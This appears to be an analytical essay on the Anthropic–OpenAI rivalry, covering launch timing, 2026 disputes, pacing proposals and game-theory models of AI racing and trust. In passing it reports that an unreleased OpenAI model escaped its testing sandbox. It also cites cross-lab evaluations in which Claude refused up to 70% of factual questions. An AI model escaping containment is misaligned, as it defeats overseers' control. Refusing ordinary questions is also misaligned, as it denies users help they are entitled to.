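
This account comes from unnamed people speaking more than three years later. Schulman did not respond to Reuters, and both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives. But journalists had reported much the same thing long before the labs were competing to list their shares. In February 2023, Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times that OpenAI's executives had ordered a quick release because they worried that rival companies would upstage them before GPT-4 was ready. That November, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel wrote in The Atlantic that the rival was Anthropic and described the rivalry as personal.

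OpenAI gave a different reason at the time. It presented ChatGPT as a free "research preview" that would help it learn from users' feedback. Roose's sources also mentioned feedback, so this was probably a real motive, but it doesn't explain why the staff had only two weeks.

The rumour might have had the same effect if it had been about a company other than Anthropic. Altman would still have lost the advantage of going first, and Roose's early report mentioned rivals in general. However, OpenAI did not rush out a chatbot when Google showed off one called LaMDA in May 2021, or when a Google engineer made headlines in June 2022 by claiming that LaMDA was sentient. Perhaps Anthropic bothered Altman more than Google did, but he may simply have expected Google to keep LaMDA mostly to itself and a start-up to release its product sooner. The commercial explanation is simpler, and it fits what OpenAI's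 executives reportedly said they were worried about.

If OpenAI would otherwise have kept to its March plan, the rush to beat Anthropic brought the launch forward by about three and a half months. The rush may also have been unnecessary, since Anthropic had already held Claude back for months and might have kept doing so. Leaders on good terms might have cleared this up with a phone call, though Altman would have had to believe what Amodei told him, and competitors who agree on launch dates risk breaking antitrust law.

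Google and Meta then had to hurry to compete with ChatGPT, which had millions of users, and Google merged its two AI research groups the following April. VandeHei writes that Hassabis had expected scientists and world leaders to govern the lab that developed modern AI, and the public to see the technology only after the lab had solved the big problems. Instead he had to join a race he didn't want. A popular chatbot threatened Google's search business, which was reason enough to respond even if no one there distrusted Altman.

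### Copying each other's products

Each lab has since changed its plans because of the other. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. In late 2025, Anthropic released a powerful update to its programming tool, Claude Code, and OpenAI put more resources into its own tool, Codex. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI testing company Arena, told Reuters that the competition was "all-out war" and that a release from either lab now makes people expect one from the other.

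Reuters goes further and calls the tension between the two men the driving force of today's biggest technological revolution. The examples in its story support a weaker claim, because they show decisions that companies also make when they admire a rival's leader. Amodei copied reasoning models because they worked, and OpenAI put more into Codex because customers liked Claude Code.

The two companies were also competing for a lot of revenue. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, cites figures from The Information for annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. OpenAI's was $25 billion by the end of February 2026. Anthropic's had just passed $19 billion, nearly three times its level two months earlier. As recently as 2025, OpenAI's revenue had been about three times Anthropic's. Any chief executive whose lead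 shrank that quickly would tell staff to work faster.

### The quarrels of 2026

The feud became much more public in 2026, but most of the famous incidents had little to do with how fast or how carefully either lab worked.

| Date | Event | Effect on speed or safety |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements | None known |
| February | Altman and Amodei don't hold hands in New Delhi | None |
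| Early 2026 | Anthropic loosens its safety policy | Direct |
| February–March | OpenAI signs a Pentagon contract while Anthropic is in dispute with the Pentagon | Possible, through limits on military use |
| June | Both labs file to list their shares | Indirect, through investors |

Soon after OpenAI decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT, Anthropic ran four Super Bowl advertisements in which somebody asks an AI assistant for advice and it abruptly starts promoting a product. They opened with the words "betrayal", "deception", "treachery" and "violation", and their tagline was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Altman replied that OpenAI would never run advertisements in the way Anthropic had shown. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei refused to hold hands* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he called the campaign "clearly dishonest" and said that Anthropic sells an expensive product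 to rich people, while OpenAI also wants to reach the billions who can't pay for a subscription.

That is a reasonable defence of advertising, and Altman had some reason to complain, since the campaign mocked something OpenAI said it would never do. According to To Vima, people at Anthropic call the strategy behind the campaign the "healthy alternative". Distrust of OpenAI therefore helps Anthropic sell Claude, so Anthropic's leaders have a commercial reason to encourage that distrust even if they sincerely share it.

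At a summit in New Delhi on February 19, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi got the technology executives on stage to join hands. Altman and Amodei, who were standing side by side, did not. Altman later said he hadn't known what was happening. A photograph of the moment spread widely, but nobody has connected it to any decision by either company.

Amodei has been harsher in private. According to To Vima, he told colleagues that the legal battle between Altman and Musk was like the fight between Hitler and Stalin. He also called Brockman's $25 million donation to a political group that supports President Trump "evil." The article includes no reply from Brockman or Altman to these remarks.

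### The Pentagon contract

The Pentagon dispute was over limits Anthropic wanted on how the American military could use Claude, particularly for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The two sides failed to agree, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, said he was declaring the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI then announced its own deal to provide AI for classified work. Anthropic later sued the government over its exclusion from defence business.

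That day Amodei sent his staff an angry Slack message, which soon leaked. He called OpenAI's statements about the deal "mendacious" and "safety theater", and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies". He wrote that the facts suggested "a pattern of behavior that I've seen often from Sam Altman". Altman had said that the contract included OpenAI's own rules against mass domestic surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. He later conceded that OpenAI had rushed the announcement and that it looked opportunistic, but said he had been trying to calm the dispute. After the leak, Amodei apologised for the tone of his message.

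The message is good evidence that Amodei distrusted Altman personally, since he wrote it for his own employees within hours of the news and referred to Altman's past conduct. But it does little to show that this distrust changed what either company did, because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms before OpenAI announced its deal, and OpenAI would presumably have wanted a large government customer no matter who ran Anthropic.

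The episode could still have weakened safety. A lab that insists on limits has less bargaining power if the customer can go to a competitor, even one with some limits of its own. A shared position might have helped both labs, and it would have been easier to reach if their leaders had been on better terms. But this is speculative, because the Pentagon could also have turned to Google or xAI.

Anthropic made a clearer concession to competition around the same time. Goldman reports that it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Under the revision, it would no longer unilaterally hold off developing a model just because it didn't yet know how to make that model safe. She attributes the change to competitive pressure, and mentions that OpenAI had dropped its explicit ban on military uses in 2024. Anthropic's reasoning would apply to any rival that kept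 developing models, even one whose leader it trusted.

### The race to list shares

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI told some investors it might go public as early as September, and many advisers expected it to file first. Anthropic announced a confidential filing on June 1, and OpenAI followed a week later. According to Reuters, each company thought listing first would influence how investors valued both of them and help establish its chief executive as the leading voice of AI. Executives at both companies pressed their bankers for information about the other's plans, so some banks set up internal barriers to prevent leaks.

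The two companies also argued about how to count revenue. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon or Google, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and later passes on the partner's share. OpenAI subtracts Microsoft's share before counting revenue. Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told employees in April that OpenAI considered Anthropic's figures inflated. Anthropic answered that it follows established accounting practices and that it is the seller, while its partners only distribute the product. Whichever company went public first would have had a better chance of making its method seem normal.

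Rivalry seems to have affected OpenAI's timetable. Three people told Reuters that Altman clashed with his finance chief, Sarah Friar, over whether the company could be ready so soon, and that he told her to work it out or hire bankers and lawyers who could. Friar has since told advisers that the leadership agrees on timing, and Altman said on CNBC that he didn't want to rush.

Then, in September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic listed its shares in November. If Altman had cared mainly about beating Amodei, he would have been reluctant to let Anthropic list first. But Friar may have been right about the timetable, and Altman may have cited safety because it was a more dignified explanation.

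### Testing each other's models

The two labs have also cooperated, sometimes while they were quarrelling. In the summer of 2025, each gave the other access to several models for evaluation, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and they published the results that August. Customers could already use these models, so the evaluations couldn't have stopped a dangerous launch, though Goldman describes such evaluations as taking place before release.

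Both companies reported strengths as well as weaknesses in each other's models, which suggests they were not only trying to embarrass a rival. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests, but that OpenAI's reasoning models behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, so it made fewer mistakes but was often unhelpful.

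At the start of that month, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken Anthropic's terms of service. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' systems was standard industry practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. The labs could evidently keep safety research separate from a commercial dispute, at least when the research took few resources and revealed no secrets.

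### The call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies needed to "pace" the development of the most powerful models. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives a timeline of what happened next:

- An hour later, Musk quoted the essay and wrote, "Dario is right." He had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but had stayed out of more recent industry-wide calls.
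- At 12:30 p.m., Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier".
- At 7 p.m., Hassabis wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct".

Musk had spent three weeks that spring trying to have Altman removed from his job, and only six months had passed since Amodei accused Altman of lying. Despite this distrust, these men took the same public position. Mark Zuckerberg, who had no comparable feud with Amodei, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). The leaders' views on slowing down don't match their personal quarrels very well.

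All four were under outside pressure. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, had left the industry a few days before and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Members of Congress wanted to act before the midterm elections, and Senator Bernie Sanders was proposing to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

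OpenAI had partly met Sacks's challenge before he made it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing. OpenAI has since described a pause in September, which may have been a second pause or a continuation of the first. In either case, Altman could point to a sacrifice OpenAI had made, and a safety failure at the company had prompted it.

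Altman also qualified his support. He wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that no amount of competitive pressure from other American companies should justify recklessness. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) adds that he thought slower progress worth accepting to maintain confidence in how American companies develop AI.

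Agreeing on the details has been harder. Later in the autumn, Altman went through three proposals with his employees that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would soon find out how hard it is to pace the technology, let alone to get every frontier lab to do so together.

### The joint statement on cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published the same statement on their websites. Researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the American government and restricted access to the findings. They also decided not to publish their methods and to add safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. Both will move their own systems to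 newer cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, calls this a rare joint statement. It is the most consequential cooperation between the two companies so far, because either could have caused great harm by publishing first to win credit for the discovery. But it required little trust, since each had found weaknesses on its own, each would have suffered if attackers had learned of them, and the government was already coordinating what to disclose and when. The companies did not promise to slow down, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

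### Anthropic's training delay

In his second essay on pacing, published on November 30, Amodei said that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He was prepared to postpone it further.

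Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, expect a smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in their model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Most of the work that leads to better models is Anthropic's other research, which continues during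 the delay. The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model. If Anthropic kept using it while AI was taking over AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

These figures are uncertain, and Lifland favours a much longer pause. But Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because they are measuring different things. Six weeks is long enough for a company to lose customers to a competitor, but gives the world very little time to prepare for superintelligence. A lab that slows down alone therefore bears most of the losses and gets little extra safety.

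Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) notes that Anthropic announced the training delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when new shareholders might have expected it to move faster. A skeptic could argue that the timing carried less risk because Anthropic had already sold them the shares.

OpenAI responded the same day with an essay by Altman and Brockman. They proposed shared safety standards and a changing limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that they also disclosed the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's own pause and wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Neither Yicai nor Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that they announced a matching delay. In OpenAI's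 *People must remain in control of the future*, they still defended competition, arguing that it drives progress and "helps prevent a concentration of power", much as OpenAI's founders had argued against Google in 2015.

Amodei expects rivals to copy good practices in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turn down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. His theory has some support, since OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's after Anthropic made the same commitment. If the two leaders' distrust controlled their decisions, we would expect Altman to have been reluctant to adopt his rival's idea.

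Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by racing towards superintelligence to set an example, Anthropic encourages others to race too. He thinks its standards are still far too low to justify this. He also points out that Amodei says a company can set an example without being in the lead. This is a serious problem for Anthropic's strategy, but it is unrelated to whether anyone trusts Altman.

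### Customers, investors, China and the case of Google DeepMind

Competition for customers and pressure from investors explain most of the decisions that sped up the labs. To win customers, OpenAI released ChatGPT early, and both labs built reasoning models and improved their programming tools. Investors put pressure on both companies by funding ever larger models. In February 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and OpenAI was hoping to go public at around $1 trillion. The companies can justify these valuations only if they keep growing very quickly.

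Competition with China limits how far the American labs can slow down, even if they cooperate perfectly. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian countries. He put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months over Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, which would require an agreement with China. Replacing Altman with someone Amodei trusted would not change Amodei's or Lifland's estimate. China is also a convenient excuse for moving fast, but it can't have been the reason for OpenAI's two-week rush in 2022, because the competitor OpenAI feared then was Anthropic.

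Google DeepMind is a useful comparison for judging how much personal distrust adds to these pressures, because Amodei seems to think well of Hassabis. Amodei considered working at DeepMind before he founded Anthropic. At Davos in January 2026, sitting beside Hassabis, he said their companies were alike in being led by researchers. This praises Hassabis as a scientist and doesn't say that he should control AGI, but it is much more favorable than "mendacious".

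If distrust of Altman made Anthropic hurry, Anthropic should compete less intensely with Google than with OpenAI, but there is little sign that it does. Anthropic and Google sell to many of the same customers, and Amodei included Google when he used the gap between American labs to measure the downside of his delay. Anthropic has not promised to wait for DeepMind or to share models with it. Its most visible joint safety work has been with OpenAI, even though Altman is the lab leader Amodei trusts least.

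Anthropic has closer business ties to Google, which has invested in it and sells Claude to its own customers. But trust in leaders doesn't explain these ties either. Amazon has a similar arrangement, and in May 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic was renting a data centre from Musk because it needed more computing power. Amodei's opinion of Altman has clearly affected Anthropic's advertising and his messages to staff, but there is much less evidence that it has affected how fast Anthropic trains and releases models.

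The important flaw in the comparison is that Hassabis doesn't own DeepMind. Amodei could trust him completely and still worry about Google, whose executives and shareholders could overrule or replace him. Anthropic might then compete just as hard with DeepMind because it distrusts Google.

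## Models of racing, distrust and reputation

A mathematical model can isolate the effect of distrust by holding the money, the technology and the number of labs fixed and changing only how much the rivals distrust each other. This can't be done with real events, since nobody can rerun the past decade with a more trusted person in charge of OpenAI. A model's results follow from its assumptions, so its percentages are useful only for comparing cases, not for estimating how likely a real disaster is.

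### Enmity in a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the best-known model of developers cutting corners to be first. It has four main assumptions:

- Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
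- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e.

Enmity (e) measures how much worse a team rates a rival's safe success than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can pass it only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Winning this way is worth just under s − Δ to the follower, since its AI would work safely with about that probability. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore cuts corners if

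s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. A leader that wants to stay in front can be no safer than

s = Δ/e

or completely safe, if Δ/e is more than 1. If the leader were more careful than this, the follower would take risks to pass it, the leader would take risks to get back in front, and so on until the follower preferred losing to taking any more risk. This matches the paper's own result for teams that know each other's capabilities.

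The table shows what happens when the lead is 0.1.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 1 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 90% |

The risk rises most at low levels of enmity. Increasing enmity from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the risk from zero to 50%, while increasing it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 10 percentage points. If the model is right, turning ordinary rivals into near-friends reduces the risk far more than turning bitter enemies into ordinary rivals.

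Enmity isn't the same as distrust, though. Suppose a founder thinks there is a probability q that a rival leader would misuse AGI so badly that the result would be as bad as a disaster. Suppose the founder would also lose a fraction a of the value of success just by not being the winner, because somebody else would get the money, the fame and the control. Then

e = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − a)

A founder with no ambition who sees a 20% chance of misuse by a rival has an enmity of 0.2, and so does a founder who trusts the rival completely but cares that much about winning. The two would behave identically, so we can't tell from how hard a lab competes whether its leader distrusts a rival or just wants to win.

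More teams also make the race more dangerous in most versions of the model. If enmity is 1 and capabilities vary over the same range as safety, the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The paper suggests building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

The model's payoffs also imply that a leader can be better off losing, which the paper doesn't discuss. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.2, staying ahead is worth only 0.5 to the leader. If the leader could irrevocably fix its safety at 1, the follower would pass it with a safety of just under 0.9, and the leader would value that outcome at about 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. But once the follower had relaxed its precautions, the leader would want to relax its own very slightly to win. It therefore needs a credible commitment, meaning a promise that others can rely on because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the leader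 worse off. A leader with an enmity of 1 would never make this promise, since it sees no value in a rival's success.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model starts with teams that are already racing, so it can explain why they are careless but not why they joined the race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) fairly criticizes the model for not accounting for the incentives behind the players' decisions to invest.

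### Racing without enmity

More recent models show that firms will race even if they have nothing against each other. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it might as well race and hope to win.

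Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that making a shared disaster worse doesn't make labs more willing to wait. In a simplified version of the argument, the first lab to deploy AGI gains V if it works, but with probability q it fails and everybody loses D. A lab expects (1 − q)V − qD if it deploys first and −qD if its rival does. The difference is (1 − q)V, which doesn't depend on D.

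This depends on the rival deploying anyway, with the same risk. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let each of two firms change its speed at any time and respond to the other. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster becomes possible only when the most advanced AI gets ahead of safety. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. In the simplest case, with a constant disaster rate λ once AI is ahead of safety, there are three possibilities:

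- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may settle into either racing or pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety does.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing isn't.

For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The lower cutoff compares the danger with the extra profit growth the firms would get if they both raced. The upper one compares it with what a firm would give up by slowing down while its rival races.

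Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether greater danger restrains a race because they differ on whether one firm's restraint can make everyone safer. Restraint can do so if the rival would also slow down, but not if the rival is about to deploy something just as dangerous. Tan states this difference explicitly and describes the model as one of a race already underway, in contrast to Abraham and colleagues' model of countries deciding whether to start one.

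None of these models requires distrust of a leader's character. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the pressure to race into impatience, harm that a lab imposes on others, and the contest for the prize, and all three would exist even if the labs' leaders trusted each other. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that competition can even slow firms down, because some delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments.

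There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them one step forward, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more but increased their risk of a setback. The researchers expected the size of this risk and people's attitudes to risk to affect these choices, but found no significant effect of either. In a follow-up analysis of 338 participants, seeing an opponent choose the unsafe option nearly doubled the odds of choosing it in the next round. People who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks.

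The players reacted to their opponents' moves, and the game gave them no reason to worry about what an opponent would do after winning. But a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment doesn't test how people behave when a disaster would hurt everyone. The findings about opponents and falling behind came from examining the data after the planned tests had failed, so they need to be replicated.

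### Trusting a rival to slow down

Distrust matters most in the middle case, where both racing and pacing are stable. Each firm wants to slow down if the other will and to race if it won't. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will settle for a rabbit if they expect to be alone. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls the same situation between countries a "trust dilemma". In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so trusting a rival to slow down doesn't help.

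*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on LessWrong, works out when one becomes the other. If both sides pause, each gets 0. If one builds AI alone, it gets W if the AI is safe and loses D if it isn't. Pausing together is stable once the probability of disaster is above

W / (W + D)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is at 10%. The formula doesn't include how bad it would be for the rival to win, because nobody wins when both sides pause.

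This seems to make enmity irrelevant, but a small extension of the post's model brings it back. Let winning be worth 1 and disaster −9, with a 20% risk of disaster and even chances if both labs build. If the rival pauses, a lab that builds anyway does worse by 1 on average than if it had paused too. If the rival builds, a lab that stays out does worse by 4e, because it gives up an even chance of being the winner. If t is the probability that the rival will pause, pausing is the better choice when

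t > 4e / (1 + 4e)

| Enmity | How sure a lab must be that its rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 1 | 80% |

Distrust of a leader can therefore block a pause in two ways. Someone who thinks Altman lies will doubt that OpenAI would keep its promise, which lowers t. Someone who thinks he wants the wrong future will fear the result if OpenAI wins, which raises e and with it the amount of trust needed for a pause. Better monitoring can fix the first problem but only partly offset the second.

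Monitoring is harder when labs keep their best models to themselves. In an extension of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that rivals see a new AI only after a fixed delay. When the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough, because a longer one lets a lab that cheats build a bigger lead before its rivals notice.

This appears to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. In one of their cases, with two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. It is 33% if each team knows only its own and 42% if each knows both. But the teams in their model choose their precautions once and never respond to what the others do. Information can therefore give them a reason to cut corners but can't help them enforce an agreement. Emery-Xu,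 Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, also find that revealing capabilities can raise or lower the risk. Rivals who learn that they are nearly level have more reason to take risks than rivals who learn that they are far apart.

### When founding a rival looks worthwhile

The race models mostly take the number of labs as given. The author devised the following example, with invented numbers, to illustrate when someone who distrusts a lab's leader would start another lab.

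If the founder does nothing, the existing lab builds AGI with a 10% risk of disaster. The founder values this future at

0.9(1 − e)

If the founder starts a new lab, the race becomes tighter and the risk rises to 15%. The new lab has a 30% chance of winning, so this future is worth

0.85[0.3 + 0.7(1 − e)]

The new lab looks worthwhile if e is more than about 0.16. In general, if the new lab wins with probability p and adds d to the risk of disaster, bringing it to r, the founder needs

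e > d / (d + p(1 − r))

| Chance that the new lab wins | Disaster risk with the new lab | Enmity needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 0.16 |
| 30% | 20% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.37 |
| 5% | 15% | 0.54 |

A founder with no personal ambition would reach an enmity of 0.16 if they saw a one-in-six chance that the existing leader would turn out to be a tyrant. They could therefore think the leader was probably fine and still decide to compete. The result also depends heavily on p, and founders are usually optimistic about their own companies. A founder whose p is really 10% but who believes it is 30% will start a lab at less than half the enmity that would justify it.

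The example assumes that the new lab makes the world more dangerous. Founders often expect the opposite, as Amodei does when he argues that rivals will copy Anthropic's good practices. If they are right, d is negative and starting the lab is worthwhile even without enmity. The founder's beliefs about d therefore matter at least as much as their opinion of the rival.

Two people who distrust each other can both conclude that they should build. Suppose Ann and Bob each have an enmity of 0.2 towards the other. The risk of disaster is 10% with one lab and 15% with two, and if both build, each has a 50% chance of winning. Bob values the result at 0.72 if Ann builds alone and at 0.765 if he builds too, so he builds, and Ann reasons the same way about him.

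Both would do better by tossing a coin and letting the winner build alone, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.81 before the toss. But the loser would then gain by breaking the agreement. And if Ann and Bob were in fact equally trustworthy, the second lab would have raised the risk of disaster by half without protecting anyone.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that too many people will act even if everyone wants only what is best for the world. When any member of a group can take a step alone, the most enthusiastic member decides whether it happens, and that person is more likely than the others to have overestimated its value. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, draws on the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has often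 paid too much.

Suppose a lab's leader is perfectly fit to run it, and ten senior colleagues each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding otherwise. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If each of the ten could raise the money for a new lab, a perfectly good leader would probably face a rival founded out of distrust. The mistake is also hard to reverse, because the nine colleagues who trust the leader can't shut down the tenth's company.

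One colleague's departure is therefore weak evidence against a leader, and may even count in the leader's favour. Suppose each colleague would recognise an unfit leader 60% of the time. It would then be very surprising for only one in ten to object if the leader were unfit, but quite ordinary if the leader were fit. Three objectors in ten would be roughly neutral evidence, and four would be about ten times likelier if the leader were unfit. These estimates hold only if colleagues judge independently and say what they think. Those with valuable shares may keep quiet, and those who talk to each other may all make the same mistake.

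Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people give some weight to what the rest of the group would decide. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* replies that people who acted without permission have often done the world a lot of good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history doesn't clearly support the principle. Dissenters have brought about many improvements, but most of them could not have increased everyone's risk of death by being wrong. A would-be founder could also ask why colleagues who know the leader equally well are staying. If they are staying for the money, their staying is weak evidence that the leader can be trusted, but if they have seen the same evidence and interpret it differently, that should make the founder less certain.

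### How reputations form

A colleague deciding whether to trust a leader has to rely on the leader's past conduct. Economists call a person's hidden character or aims their "type", and define reputation as others' beliefs about that type, which they update based on what they observe.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, start from a puzzle about a chain store that faces one possible competitor after another, each in a different town. The store can respond to each new competitor with a costly price war or share the market. A fully rational store never fights and every competitor enters, even though fighting early ought to deter later competitors. The store won't fight in the last town because there are no later competitors to deter. Everyone knows this, so fighting in the second-to-last town is pointless too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first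 town.

The result changes if competitors think there is even a 10% chance that the store enjoys price wars. An ordinary store then has a reason to fight, because giving in once would reveal that it doesn't enjoy them. A competitor stays out as long as the probability that the store enjoys fighting is above bⁿ, where n is the number of towns left, b is the competitor's gain if the store shares the market, and 1 − b is its loss in a price war. If b is 0.5, 10% is above 0.5⁴ but below 0.5³, so in a chain of 20 towns the first 17 competitors stay out and only the last three might enter.

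The same reasoning applies to a reputation for honesty. While many rounds remain, a dishonest leader gains by behaving exactly like an honest one. This good conduct benefits everyone who deals with the leader, but they can infer almost nothing from it about whether the leader is honest. They learn most near the end, when a dishonest leader has less to lose by cheating.

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that a state can reassure a suspicious rival by making a concession that a state planning to attack would be unwilling to make. Mikhail Gorbachev's 1988 announcement that he would withdraw large numbers of Soviet troops and tanks from Eastern Europe was persuasive because a leader who meant to invade the West would have needed them. Peaceful statements alone would not have reassured the West, since an aggressor could have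 made them too.

A signal from an AI lab is informative if a power-seeking leader would lose more by sending it than an honest one would. A large donation to safety research isn't very informative, because someone who hopes to control AGI would gladly make it. Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks is somewhat better, since it gives up part of a lead, but a patient and ambitious leader could accept that too. Giving outsiders the power to remove the leader would be much more informative, provided they could actually use it, because a would-be dictator would lose most of what they wanted, while an honest leader would lose little unless the outsiders were foolish or hostile.

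### How much should three incidents count?

Bayes' rule can update trust in a leader after an incident. It multiplies the earlier odds that the leader is honest by the probability of the incident if the leader is honest, divided by its probability if the leader is dishonest.

Suppose an observer is 80% sure that a leader is honest, or odds of 4 to 1. The observer then learns of an incident, such as a false statement to the board, that is six times as likely if the leader is dishonest. The odds fall to 4 to 6, so the observer is now 40% sure that the leader is honest. After three independent incidents of this kind, the odds are 4 to 216, or about 2%.

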